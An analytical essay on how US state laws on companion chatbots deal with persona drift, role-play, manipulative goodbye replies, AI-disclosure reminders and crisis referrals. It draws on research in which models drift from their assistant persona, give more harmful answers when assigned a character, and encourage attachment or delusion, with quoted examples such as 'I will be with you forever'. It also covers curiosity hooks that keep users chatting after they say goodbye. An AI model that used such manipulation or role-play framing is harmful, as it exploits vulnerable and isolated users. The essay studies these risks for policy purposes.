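Several state laws forbid particular chatbot outputs, such as claims to be human, romantic messages to a child and pleas not to leave. These rules apply whatever caused the output, so they cover some of the results of persona drift and role-play. But no state requires operators to measure or limit the drift itself. The laws deal more directly with companions that pressure users to stay, although Oregon's clause on goodbyes does not cover the tactic that kept users chatting longest in one experiment.

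Developers train a model to write as a character, a helpful and harmless assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes the view that this assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in from patterns in its training text. Persona drift occurs when a conversation pulls the model away from the assistant character without anyone intending it. A user can also ask the model to play someone else. On a companion app, the operator has often written a different character into the system prompt, so the user may never meet the default assistant.

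### How researchers located the assistant inside a model

As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. They studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose activations outsiders can inspect.

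The team had each model play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a trickster. The model answered 240 questions as each character under five different instructions, and the team discarded answers that did not fit the role. They then averaged the model's activations for each character and for its answers as itself. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role-playing character to the default assistant.

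A separate calculation supported this choice of direction. It found that the characters differed most along a scale from fantastical figures to professionals such as reviewers and analysts. The default assistant was very close to the professional end in all three models.

Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes what it writes. When the researchers instructed Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that it was a language model developed by Alibaba. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Many of the new laws forbid this kind of claim.

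### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the default assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it when a user worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. The replies furthest from that persona tended to come just after messages that disclosed vulnerability or pressed the model to describe its inner experience.

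The latest message mattered more than the model's earlier position. The message's content explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the change from the previous reply. In one conversation, a series of practical questions moved Qwen from playing a criminal back towards the assistant persona. It then refused the next harmful request about half the time. This kind of drift therefore differs from a safeguard that weakens over hours. Fifteen turns fit easily within California's one-hour session cap, so the cap would rarely interrupt this drift.

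To test whether distance from the assistant leads to harm, the researchers gave models a role at the start of 2,750 conversations and then asked harmful questions. Models further from the assistant gave harmful answers more often (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52), and models close to it almost never did. Distance alone is not harmful, though. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

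That experiment used assigned roles, so it provides little evidence about drift that nobody asked for. The evidence for unrequested drift comes from individual conversations. Qwen wrote "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind" to a user who believed they were uncovering AI sentience, although the user had mentioned worried relatives. It wrote "I will be with you forever" to an increasingly isolated user. Llama was cautious with a distressed user at first but eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. These examples show that the failure can happen within an ordinary-looking conversation, but not how often it happens, because the researchers selected them and people or models played the users.

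### Can developers limit drift?

Lu and colleagues tested a remedy called activation capping. While the model writes, a program checks how far the model's activations lie along the Assistant Axis. If the value falls below a set floor, the program adds just enough to raise it to the floor. With a floor of 10, it would add 3 to a value of 7 and leave a value of 12 unchanged.

The researchers tested capping in Qwen and Llama with prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability, including math and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across the three models. A 60% reduction from those rates would still leave roughly 26 to 35% of replies harmful.

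To test capping against unintended drift, the team replayed their example conversations with the same user messages. The capped models were warm but more careful, and suggested that isolated users also turn to other people. This is encouraging, but a few replays are much weaker evidence than the 60% figure, which concerns deliberate attacks. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model from another firm normally lacks.

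Later work found that coding does not always keep a model in character, although the 15-turn conversations had suggested that it does. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long work sessions, mostly in coding, and tested 23 models on one of them. They paused the session at 12 points and asked an unrelated question, such as the model's favorite programming language. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after meaningless text of the same length. The drop often appeared by the earliest point measured and did not steadily grow.

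Most of what Ding and colleagues measured was harmless, such as a model saying it preferred Python instead of saying it had no preferences. But New York's Article 48 forbids chatbots from presenting outputs to minors as their personal opinions, so the same answer to a 16-year-old programmer could break the law. Inserting a short reminder and an example of the intended style restored the assistant's usual manner in nearly all the models measured. An operator can do this without access to the model's internals, which capping requires.

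Drift can also go in the opposite direction. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that models assigned a sarcastic or a cold character moved back towards their default over 100 turns. A companion's character could fade in the same way. That would help if the character were more possessive than the default, but could hurt if the operator had written safety rules into it.

Developers also have no single axis that they can copy from one setting to another. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, not as the unique location of the assistant. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the assistant's direction in other languages with the English axis, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.73 for languages with plentiful training text and 0.60 for those with little. A monitor built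 from English conversations would probably work less well for a teenager who writes in a language with little training text.

### Attachment under pressure

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to companionship. A language model played four adults, aged 22 to 58, who gradually treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it and let it replace other people. The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight consumer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They scored every reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment.

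Six of the eight models encouraged attachment significantly more under the combined pressure than with an ordinary user. The exceptions were Anthropic's two Claude models. One Gemini model told a widower, "You aren't just a session of data to me". A Grok model told a user to "come to me first" because it was always available.

The size of the differences depends on which model did the scoring. The main judge was a Claude model, which might have favored other Claude models. A second judge, an OpenAI model, ranked the eight models in almost the same order, but its scores showed a significant increase in only four. The highest average score was 7.1 times the lowest with the Claude judge and 2.4 times with the OpenAI judge. Larger and smaller models from the same company resembled each other, so Singh and colleagues think the company's training matters more than the model's size.

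Scores rose from turn to turn in five models but stayed flat in GPT-5. The rise could reflect drift, but the simulated users also made more extreme statements each turn, so the test cannot separate the two effects. Under the laws, the users' ages matter more than whether the models drifted. Most states would not forbid either quoted reply to an adult, even if they would forbid it to a child.

### How fictional framing weakens safeguards

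A writer may need a chatbot to voice a suicidal character or a murderer, so a model that refused every dark line would be useless for fiction. But role-play can also make a model treat a real request as part of a story. In tests by Lu and colleagues, three models gave harmful answers to only 0.5 to 4.5% of harmful questions asked on their own, but to at least 65% when the models were assigned a character. These rates pool 44 categories of harm, so they show that role-play is a general weakness but not how much it affects self-harm or sexual content. Newer commercial models may also resist better than the three tested.

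Tests of companion apps provide more direct evidence on self-harm. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, compared companion apps with general assistants in simulated conversations with a suicidal user. Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 warning signs per trial, against 5.0 for the general assistants. Grok 4.3, a general assistant, was in the same high-harm group as the companions, so product type did not fully explain the difference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did clearly best.

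*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) simulated high-risk users on Replika and found that the app often mirrored or normalized self-harm, disordered eating and violent fantasies. Neither study compared the same underlying model with and without a fictional character, so neither can show how much of the problem the character caused. The apps also differ in their models, filters and instructions.

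The evidence on sexual content is thinner. Parents and experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) worried that innocent role-play could suddenly change direction. One described a companion that began holding a young person in its arms after they mentioned wanting to draw. This illustrates how a story can turn intimate without a request, but not how often that happens.

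The Raine case, in which the family says Adam told ChatGPT he was building a character, shows why operators can't assume fiction is safe. But most people who say they are writing about a character probably are, so operators can't treat fiction as a warning sign either.

### Why fiction platforms are harder to fix

A general assistant can step out of a story when the subject becomes dangerous, with little disruption for most users. On a role-play platform, that interruption spoils what the user came for. Role-play and storytelling may also share some of a model's internal mechanisms, which would make it difficult to suppress one without damaging the other. *Many Are My Names* identified features, or recurring patterns in a model's activations, most of which were barely active when the model answered as the assistant. They were more active in role-play and most active in story-writing.

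Safety training already makes models somewhat worse at fiction. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models known for strong safety training, such as Claude, were particularly bad at playing villains, replacing calculated deception with crude aggression. A platform that sells fiction therefore has a commercial reason to choose a model with weaker limits.

A better rule would let a character remain frightening while the model checks for real danger. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models follow their assigned roles, includes such a rule for a game villain. The villain stays in character during ordinary fictional conflict, but must calm things down at once if the player shows real distress, asks to stop or gives an age under 18. The model still has to determine whether "I can't go on" comes from the player or the player's character.

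The number of characters adds to the problem. Character.AI has more than 10 million made by users, including figures from preschool television, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). To make one, a user only has to write a name, a description and a greeting. The operator can remove a character with an openly sexual description, but it can't tell from a bland description what the model will write fifty turns into a conversation. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) points out that the model and the user write sexual content together, so nobody can review it in advance. It also warns that broad filters would block adults who use fiction to explore sexuality privately.

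### What happens when a user says goodbye

Some companion characters try to keep the user from leaving. The best evidence is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025). The researchers had a language model chat with six companion apps for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. They classified the app's reply to the goodbye as manipulative if, for example, it expressed hurt, hinted at something the user would miss or described physically holding the user back.

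Across five of the apps, 37% of replies were manipulative: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellness, produced no manipulative replies, which shows that an operator can build a companion that lets people leave. The audit does not establish that the other companies wrote these replies deliberately, since a model that imitates human conversation could produce some of them without being instructed to.

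The team next tested the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a bot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply. After a neutral farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds on average. The table shows how long they stayed after the manipulative replies and whether Oregon's clause on goodbyes, as I read its wording below, covers each tactic.

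| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average stay after goodbye | Covered by Oregon's clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | Only if it aims at guilt or sympathy |
| Claiming to be hurt or abandoned | 21% | 42 seconds | Yes |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | Only if it aims at guilt or sympathy |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | Probably not |
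| Describing physical restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | Probably not |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

The most effective reply was a hint that the companion had one more thing to say. People who received it sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the neutral farewell. Curiosity explained part of this effect, while the other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to answer. Enjoyment explained none of it. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued, and in three-quarters of them the user had repeated that they wanted to leave.

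In a second experiment, the effect was the same after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so the hook does not depend on a long relationship. In a third, people who read a clinging or coercive reply were more inclined to quit the app and warn others, but the curiosity hook bothered them no more than a neutral reply. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to remove the hook, though they do have one to remove clinging replies.

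The extra time averaged less than 90 seconds and all the participants were adults, so De Freitas and colleagues did not show that these replies harm children. Their experiments may also understate the role of guilt, which had no measurable effect after a single chat. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it.

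### The clauses on leaving and engagement

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) comes closest to covering the behavior in the Harvard study. When a minor wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete the account, the operator must take reasonable measures against unsolicited messages of distress, loneliness or abandonment, and against other attempts to arouse "guilt or sympathy". A curiosity hook fits none of these descriptions. Oregon separately restricts systems of rewards meant to maximize the time a minor spends with the chatbot, but a single hint probably wouldn't count as one.

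Washington's wording is broader. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the House's version of the bill, restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Its eight examples include simulated distress at a goodbye, prompts to return for emotional support, and requests for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* describes the same general restriction in the signed act. Because the eight techniques are only examples, a regulator could argue that a curiosity hook also counts. An operator could respond that the hook prolongs a chat, not an emotional relationship.

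The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objected that the bill was too vague and should regulate specific, testable product features. Oregon's more specific clause shows the drawback of that approach, since an operator can comply with it and still use the most effective tactic.

California's Adam's Law restricts discouraging a child from taking breaks. It doesn't mention goodbyes, but a chatbot that answers one with "You're leaving already?" might violate this restriction. New York prohibits "emotional appeals" to minors, which clearly covers a companion that begs a child to stay. It also prohibits outputs that optimize engagement at the expense of safety guardrails, but a harmless-looking hook can prolong a conversation without overriding any guardrail.

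### The clauses on humanity, romance and relationships

Washington's restriction on chatbots claiming to be human is unusual because it protects adults as well as minors, and it applies even when the user asks directly. Oregon and California restrict claims to be human or sentient, but only toward minors. California's restriction also covers claims to be conscious or capable of emotion.

Oregon's clause is awkwardly structured, but the legislature probably meant it to restrict simulated romance even when a chatbot is clearly labeled as an AI. The clause restricts statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are talking to a human, and gives simulated romance and emotional dependence as examples. An operator could argue that a love letter from a clearly labeled AI is allowed because nobody would mistake the AI for a person, but the examples would then have little effect.

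California's Adam's Law more clearly covers the kind of attachment that Lu and colleagues observed in one test, when Llama told a distressed user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". The law restricts claims to understand a child through a "special or unique relationship", romantic interest in the child, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. New York goes further by prohibiting any output that states or implies a personal relationship with a minor.

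These clauses cover claims of lived experience and some other features of the relationship-seeking models that made adults more attached in a randomized trial. They don't cover others, such as humor. Pincus, in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, told Washington legislators that the most powerful technique of all was the chatbot's use of "I", which the bill did not mention. This is an opinion, not a finding, but it shows how much of a simulated relationship a chatbot can maintain without making any of the banned statements.

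Rules about professional roles leave a similar gap. Several states forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and New York prohibits implying a professional relationship with a minor. California restricts attempts to diagnose or treat a child unless the product is a regulated medical device. Connecticut, according to Tobey and colleagues, forbids offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of "offering mental health services", with narrow exceptions. Such rules are easy to apply to a character called a therapist, but models also drifted when simulated users confided in an ordinary assistant with no professional title.

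### What the laws require about drift

The texts from California, New York, Oregon and Washington contain no general duty to measure drift, and Tobey and colleagues mention none in their comparison of all twelve states. California's condition about degrading safety measures applies only to persistent memory for older teenagers. The state's risk assessments could include drift, but an operator has to assess harms to children, not how far the model has moved from its default character.

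Lawmakers have good reasons to regulate the output instead. Distance from the assistant persona can be harmless, as with the angel, and a legal limit on it could restrict ordinary fiction. Outsiders also can't measure activations in a closed model. New York's prohibition applies "at any point" in an interaction, so a forbidden reply on turn 90 counts as much as one on turn 1, and the operator can't excuse it as drift.

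Some replies that result from persona drift still fall outside the lists. Qwen encouraged a user's theory about AI sentience without any romance or attempt to keep the user from leaving. A regulator could challenge the reply as flattery, but the main danger was that it strengthened a false belief. Most of the lists also do not apply to adult users.

Connecticut and Colorado come closer to making operators look for drift. Connecticut's test depends on what a chatbot is foreseeably capable of, and published examples of drift make it harder to argue that a harmful reply was unforeseeable. Colorado requires operators to take reasonable measures against responses that simulate emotional dependence toward minors. In August 2026 its attorney general proposed rules for judging those measures, partly by how well the operator tests, monitors and corrects its chatbot. If the rules are adopted, an operator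 that tested only opening messages would have a weak defense, although testing would be only one of several factors.

### User-made characters and video games

The platform is responsible for the characters its users create, because the laws apply to whoever makes the chatbot available. Oregon's definition covers any person who makes a companion available to users, so read literally, it might include a teenager who publishes a character. Regulators would have little reason to pursue the teenager, though, because the platform controls the model and the filters.

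California's risk assessment rules are poorly suited to platforms that host many characters. An operator may use a single assessment for a "comparable set" of chatbots. If each character counts as a separate chatbot, a platform with millions of them will depend on that provision. The law does not specify how similar characters must be to share an assessment, and a cartoon puppy and a jealous boyfriend can present very different risks to a child even when they run on the same model.

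The bans on claiming to be human are also hard to apply to fiction. Suppose a chatbot playing Sherlock Holmes mentions his childhood to a 15-year-old. In California, the operator can argue that only the character is claiming to be human. New York prevents that argument by prohibiting outputs that suggest the chatbot is a "real or fictional" character who is human, is alive or feels human emotions. For minors, this rules out most role-play with human characters, including educational role-play that doesn't resemble romance or friendship.

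Like California's SB 243, the Oregon and Washington laws exempt some video game characters. A role-play app cannot easily qualify by calling itself a game, because an exempt character must stick to the game and avoid subjects such as mental health and self-harm. A character that runs on a general language model may not qualify if a player can talk it into discussing those subjects.

The condition could also discourage a useful safeguard. The villain specified in *RoleFUZZER* must respond when a player shows real distress. Oregon exempts a game character only if it "does not respond to input" on subjects such as self-harm, so a villain that stopped the game to offer a crisis line could lose the exemption. A studio could instead have a separate classifier display the referral outside the character's dialogue, though a regulator might still treat the character and classifier as one piece of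 software. Washington requires only that the character be unable to "discuss" these subjects, so a brief referral is more likely to be allowed there.

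## Do reminders that a chatbot is not human reduce harm?

Most adults who talk to a chatbot already know that it is software, so a reminder gives them no new information. It could still protect the few people who mistake a chatbot for a person, such as young children or adults with dementia. No published trial appears to have tested a reminder required by state law. The closest experiments tested labels in a single short conversation. They suggest that a label has some effect if it corrects a false belief but almost none otherwise.

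### Who gets which notice

The weakest disclosure duty applies only where a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. California and Oregon use this test for adults, and Maine has a similar one. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) points out that this test can exempt the products with the greatest emotional risks. Someone who builds their own companion on Character.AI, for example, knows it isn't human. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar exception where it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI.

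Other laws require reminders on a schedule. New York requires one at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that for users of all ages, while Connecticut, Hawaii and Washington shorten the interval to an hour for minors.

According to LegiScan's text, California's SB 243 requires operators to send a notice every three hours, only to users they know are minors, with a reminder to take a break and a statement that the chatbot is not human. A 15-year-old who gave a false birth date may therefore see neither message. From July 2027, Adam's Law will instead require "usage reminders" and an AI notice, in language suited to a child, that operators repeat "periodically during extended interactions", but it sets no interval.

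### California's six-month gap

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three-hour reminder requirement on 1 January 2027, six months before its own reminders begin. GovBuddy's text shows that the same deletion removes SB 243's limits on sexual content for known minors during those months.

Another bill, SB 300, could have prevented this. Its January 2026 version kept the three-hour reminder in the section that Adam's Law rewrites (GovBuddy, *SB 300*, 2026). The Assembly moved the bill to its inactive file on 30 August, so it will not close the gap.

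The gap will probably have little practical effect. New York still requires reminders, and Washington and Oregon begin requiring them on the day the gap opens, so a national company has little reason to switch them off in California alone. An operator that serves only California could lawfully switch them off, and would then have to notify minors only where a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human.

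A three-hour reminder would also make little sense after July, because a child on default settings will have at most two hours a day. "Periodically" therefore has to mean a shorter interval. The default session limit is one hour, so the notice would have to reappear within the hour to count as a repeat. An operator could argue that an hour is not an "extended" interaction, and the statute does not settle whether it is.

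### How many conversations last three hours?

A reminder can only work if the user is still chatting when it appears. The median conversation that Chu and colleagues collected had about 30 turns. At one exchange a minute, it would last half an hour, a sixth of the time before a three-hour reminder appears.

Operators know how long their users' sessions last, but the laws do not require them to publish this data. A simple assumption gives a rough idea of how many sessions would trigger a reminder. If half of all sessions end within the first 30 minutes, half of the remaining ones end in the next 30, and so on, a quarter of sessions would reach one hour and one in 64 would reach three hours. The table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer typical sessions.

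| Half of sessions end within | Sessions that reach one hour, per 1,000 | Sessions that reach three hours, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 63 | Fewer than 1 |
| 30 minutes | 250 | 16 |
| 60 minutes | 500 | 125 |

Very long sessions are probably more common than this assumption allows, because a small group of users talks for hours. A three-hour reminder targets those users, so it could be useful even if most people never see it. But conversations can go wrong much sooner. Models drifted from their trained character within 15 turns in one set of tests, and companion apps' replies to a goodbye kept people chatting even when they had talked for only five minutes.

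Even heavy use might not trigger many reminders. Adam Raine averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT in March 2025, according to his family. A three-hour rule would have produced one reminder a day if he had spent that time in one sitting, and possibly none if he had spread it over several sessions. SB 243 refers to "continuing" interactions but doesn't define how long a pause restarts the three-hour count. An hourly rule would have produced up to three reminders a day, though a teenager who came to ChatGPT for help with schoolwork is unlikely to have thought it was a person.

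### When people believe they are talking to a human

The main theory behind these notices is that deception causes harm. People who think a human is listening may trust the chatbot, grow attached to it or follow its advice for reasons that would disappear if they knew the truth. The best evidence for this theory comes from two randomized studies with 492 students in Germany (Kleinert, Waldschütz et al., 2026, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*).

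Each student spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to set questions with an unseen partner. The researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance from real people and from Google's PaLM 2 model, which made up six fictional students. Afterwards, the participants showed how close they felt to their partner by picking one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant greater closeness.

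In the first study, the researchers told all the students that their partner was human. When the questions were personal, students felt closer to the AI than to the real people (4.48 points versus 3.85). The AI's answers contained more words about the self, feelings and relationships, and students felt closer to partners who wrote that way. With small talk, the difference in closeness was not significant.

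The second study tested how labeling a partner as an AI or a human affects closeness. Both groups read the same sets of answers, but students who believed their partner was an AI rated closeness at 3.72 on average, compared with 4.17 for those who believed it was human. The AI label therefore reduced closeness but did not prevent it from growing. Closeness rose during the conversation by about 1.0 point among students who expected an AI and by 1.2 points among those who expected a human.

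The paper's full title, which says that AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human", overstates this result. The label's effect did not differ significantly between the AI's answers and the human answers. The safer conclusion is that people feel somewhat less close to any partner they believe to be an AI.

This is probably close to the largest effect a notice at the start could have, because the comparison group had been lied to. Companion users usually have no false belief for a notice to correct. The researchers also excluded people with mental health problems and gave the label only once, before the conversation, so their result cannot show how repeated reminders affect a lonely person who has used the same companion for a year.

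### Who might really be deceived?

A young child may not understand what an AI is, and an adult with dementia may read a notice and forget it. Repeated reminders make the most sense for such users, although repetition may not help a child who didn't understand the first notice. Adam's Law deals with this problem better than the older laws by requiring language that a child is likely to notice and understand.

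The chatbot can also contradict the notice. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether models disclose that they are AI when a user asks. In role-play, models with longer character descriptions disclosed it less often, even when the description didn't include instructions on how to answer. The instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked" worked better for some models than for others. The program can display a notice regardless of what the model says, so a confused user has at least one reliable answer.

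Researchers at the University of British Columbia studied 334 Reddit posts by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. The researchers suggest that reminders within the chat could help. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, the first author, Karen Shen, said that some users don't know chatbots are not real "because they're so convincing". But the team did not test reminders, and at least one of the users it quotes already knew the chatbot was not human. This person wondered why humanity had refused them the kindness "that a robot was offering me".

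### When people already know

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested what a label does for people who don't mistake the chatbot for a human. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. A third saw no label. Another third saw a card labeled "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout it. The rest saw the same banner and a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

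| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label and banner | 13.1 points |
| AI label, banner and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, and any effect on how warmly people felt about the chatbot was smaller than about 5 points in 100. People noticed the label, since 98% of those who saw only the AI label remembered it afterwards. But they didn't need it, because even without a label, 98 to 99% of participants said they had talked to an AI.

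That leaves 1 or 2% who did not, although some of them may have ticked the wrong box. A notice could help such a small group without changing the average. The share could be higher among children or on companion apps, where characters have human names and life stories, but this experiment included neither.

The experiment tested political persuasion in chats of at most six turns, not months of companionship. But a permanent banner is a stronger reminder than a notice every three hours, and it did not make people more wary. The result fits the experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which an AI label did not protect people from sycophantic advice.

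Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do halved its influence. These people also rated it 5 points colder than people who saw only the AI label. The nearest equivalent for a companion app might be a notice that the company earns more when users stay longer, or that the chatbot tends to agree with them. Nobody has shown that this works for attachment. In a simulation by Chandra and colleagues, warning an ideal reasoner lowered the risk of delusional spirals but did not eliminate it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their notice might also lose its effect as people get used to it.

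### Can reminders make things worse?

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, argue that mandatory reminders could do harm. Their February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* presents no original experiment. Some of its claims have much better evidence than others.

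They first argue that reminders will not prevent attachment. Several studies they cite found that people in relationships with chatbots know their companions are not human and become attached anyway. This claim is well supported. Kleinert and colleagues also found that closeness grew after an AI label.

Reminders could also strengthen attachment, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. In it, Campos-Castillo says that people open up more readily when they know no human is listening, since a chatbot will not judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder might increase both confiding and attachment.

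Each step is plausible, but nobody has tested the whole sequence. It is also in some tension with the first claim. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder could make them confide only by bringing that fact to mind, which might just as easily make the relationship feel less real.

Evidence is mixed on whether people confide more when they see a chatbot as non-human. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) describes a survey in which people who saw an AI as clearly non-human and also scored high on a measure of similarity had about 11 times the baseline group's odds of having disclosed something deeply personal. The survey cannot show which came first, and the higher odds were for the combination, not for seeing the AI as non-human alone. When Kleinert and colleagues assigned the AI label at random, it did not make students more open: they wrote about 8% less to a supposed AI,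 with the same proportion of personal words.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminders could cause distress. Some users take comfort in a companion but are sad that it is not a person, and a reminder could deepen that sadness. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a participant who was sharing personal difficulties with a chatbot and wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", adding that it felt like having no one else. This shows that knowing a chatbot is not human can hurt, but not that a notice makes the hurt worse, because the study does not attribute the sadness to one.

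Their gravest concern is that a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts by telling an isolated person that their companion exists somewhere they cannot reach. One young person who died by suicide had written in a final message of wanting to join a chatbot in its reality. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo also described two teenagers who had died after regularly talking to chatbots. Both had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community whose members try to move to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo acknowledged that stress and mental illness might explain both the chatbot use and the wish to shift. None of these accounts shows that a reminder played any part.

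These arguments are not strong enough to justify repealing the notices, but they are a good reason to test reminders on isolated users before more states require them every hour instead of every three. More frequent reminders would increase any harm as well as any benefit.

### What a reminder could usefully say

Telling users "You are talking to an AI" corrects the belief that the chatbot is a person, but not the belief that it is conscious or loves them, which someone can hold while knowing that it is software. A user who thinks they have awakened a sentient machine may take the notice as confirmation. Guingrich and Graziano summarize earlier research which found that lonely people are more inclined to see human qualities in AI, so this belief may be most common among the people most at risk.

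A bill proposed in North Carolina, SB 624, would require companion chatbots to disclose that they are statistical models that imitate conversation, that they are not sentient and that they do not feel emotions such as love, according to Frei and Sparzynski. New York's Article 47, as enacted, requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, although Campos-Castillo described the state's notice as also saying that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion".

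A notice that does more to correct a user's false beliefs might also cause more distress. Telling a grieving widower that his companion chatbot feels nothing for him could hurt him more than telling him that it runs on a computer. Nobody has compared the two messages.

Experts disagree about when to show a reminder. Frei and Sparzynski suggest limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where the risk of attachment is greatest. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do the most damage in these same conversations, and want researchers to find out when operators should pause them. A fixed schedule avoids having to choose which conversations get reminders, but a notice can then appear while a user is disclosing suicidal thoughts. New York and California do not let operators delay a scheduled notice, even when the user is in distress.

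### Break reminders

A prompt to take a break is instead meant for users who may have lost track of time or find it hard to stop. It could help even users who know they are talking to a chatbot, and it doesn't tell them anything painful about their companion. If it works, it also leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong. No published trial of break prompts in companion chatbots appears to exist either.

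Results from similar pop-ups in online casinos and social media apps would not carry over directly to chatbots. A casino's message can show gamblers how much they have lost, which they may not have added up. Unlike a slot machine, a companion chatbot can also urge a user to stay, so it might undo a break reminder within seconds. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say kept people chatting after they had said goodbye.

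Adam's Law requires usage reminders and restricts discouraging a child from taking breaks. SB 243 requires only the reminders, and California requires neither measure for adults.

### What a trial would need

Knox and colleagues wrote in November 2025, soon after SB 243 passed, that it was unclear how effective the law's notices and crisis protocols would be. A trial could resolve much of this uncertainty about the notices. An operator could randomly assign regular users to a notice at the start, a reminder every three hours or a reminder every hour, then compare the groups' time on the app, dependence and distress after several weeks. It could also separately test break prompts and not-human messages, which SB 243 combines. Legally, the group with the fewest reminders would have to be in a state that doesn't require more than that group receives.

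Such a trial would need about 700 people in each of its three groups to have a good chance of detecting a small difference of 0.15 standard deviations. The total of 2,100 is close to the 2,028 in the main companionship trial by Kirk and colleagues. The trial would have to include lonely and distressed users, whom Kleinert and colleagues excluded, and clinicians would need to monitor them. It would still be far too small to measure an effect on suicide.

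From 2027, researchers could run a cheaper but weaker test by comparing teenagers in Washington, which will require hourly reminders for minors, with teenagers in Oregon, which will require them every three hours. The comparison would work only if operators share their data and do not apply the strictest schedule everywhere.

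## Do crisis referrals prevent self-harm?

A hotline referral probably helps some suicidal users and costs an operator almost nothing. But many people who see one do not call, and the chatbot's next reply can still be dangerous. All twelve states require operators to detect suicidal users and refer them to help. Fewer restrict what the chatbot writes afterwards, and only a handful require anything more if the danger continues. In the broadest recent test, companion apps rarely gave referrals, and most became more harmful once a simulated user had a plan.

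### What each law requires

A complete crisis protocol has four steps. The operator detects that a user is at risk, refers the user to people who can help, keeps the model's next replies from making things worse, and follows up if the danger continues. Each step can fail separately. The family in the Raine case says that OpenAI's classifier flagged hundreds of messages and that the conversations continued.

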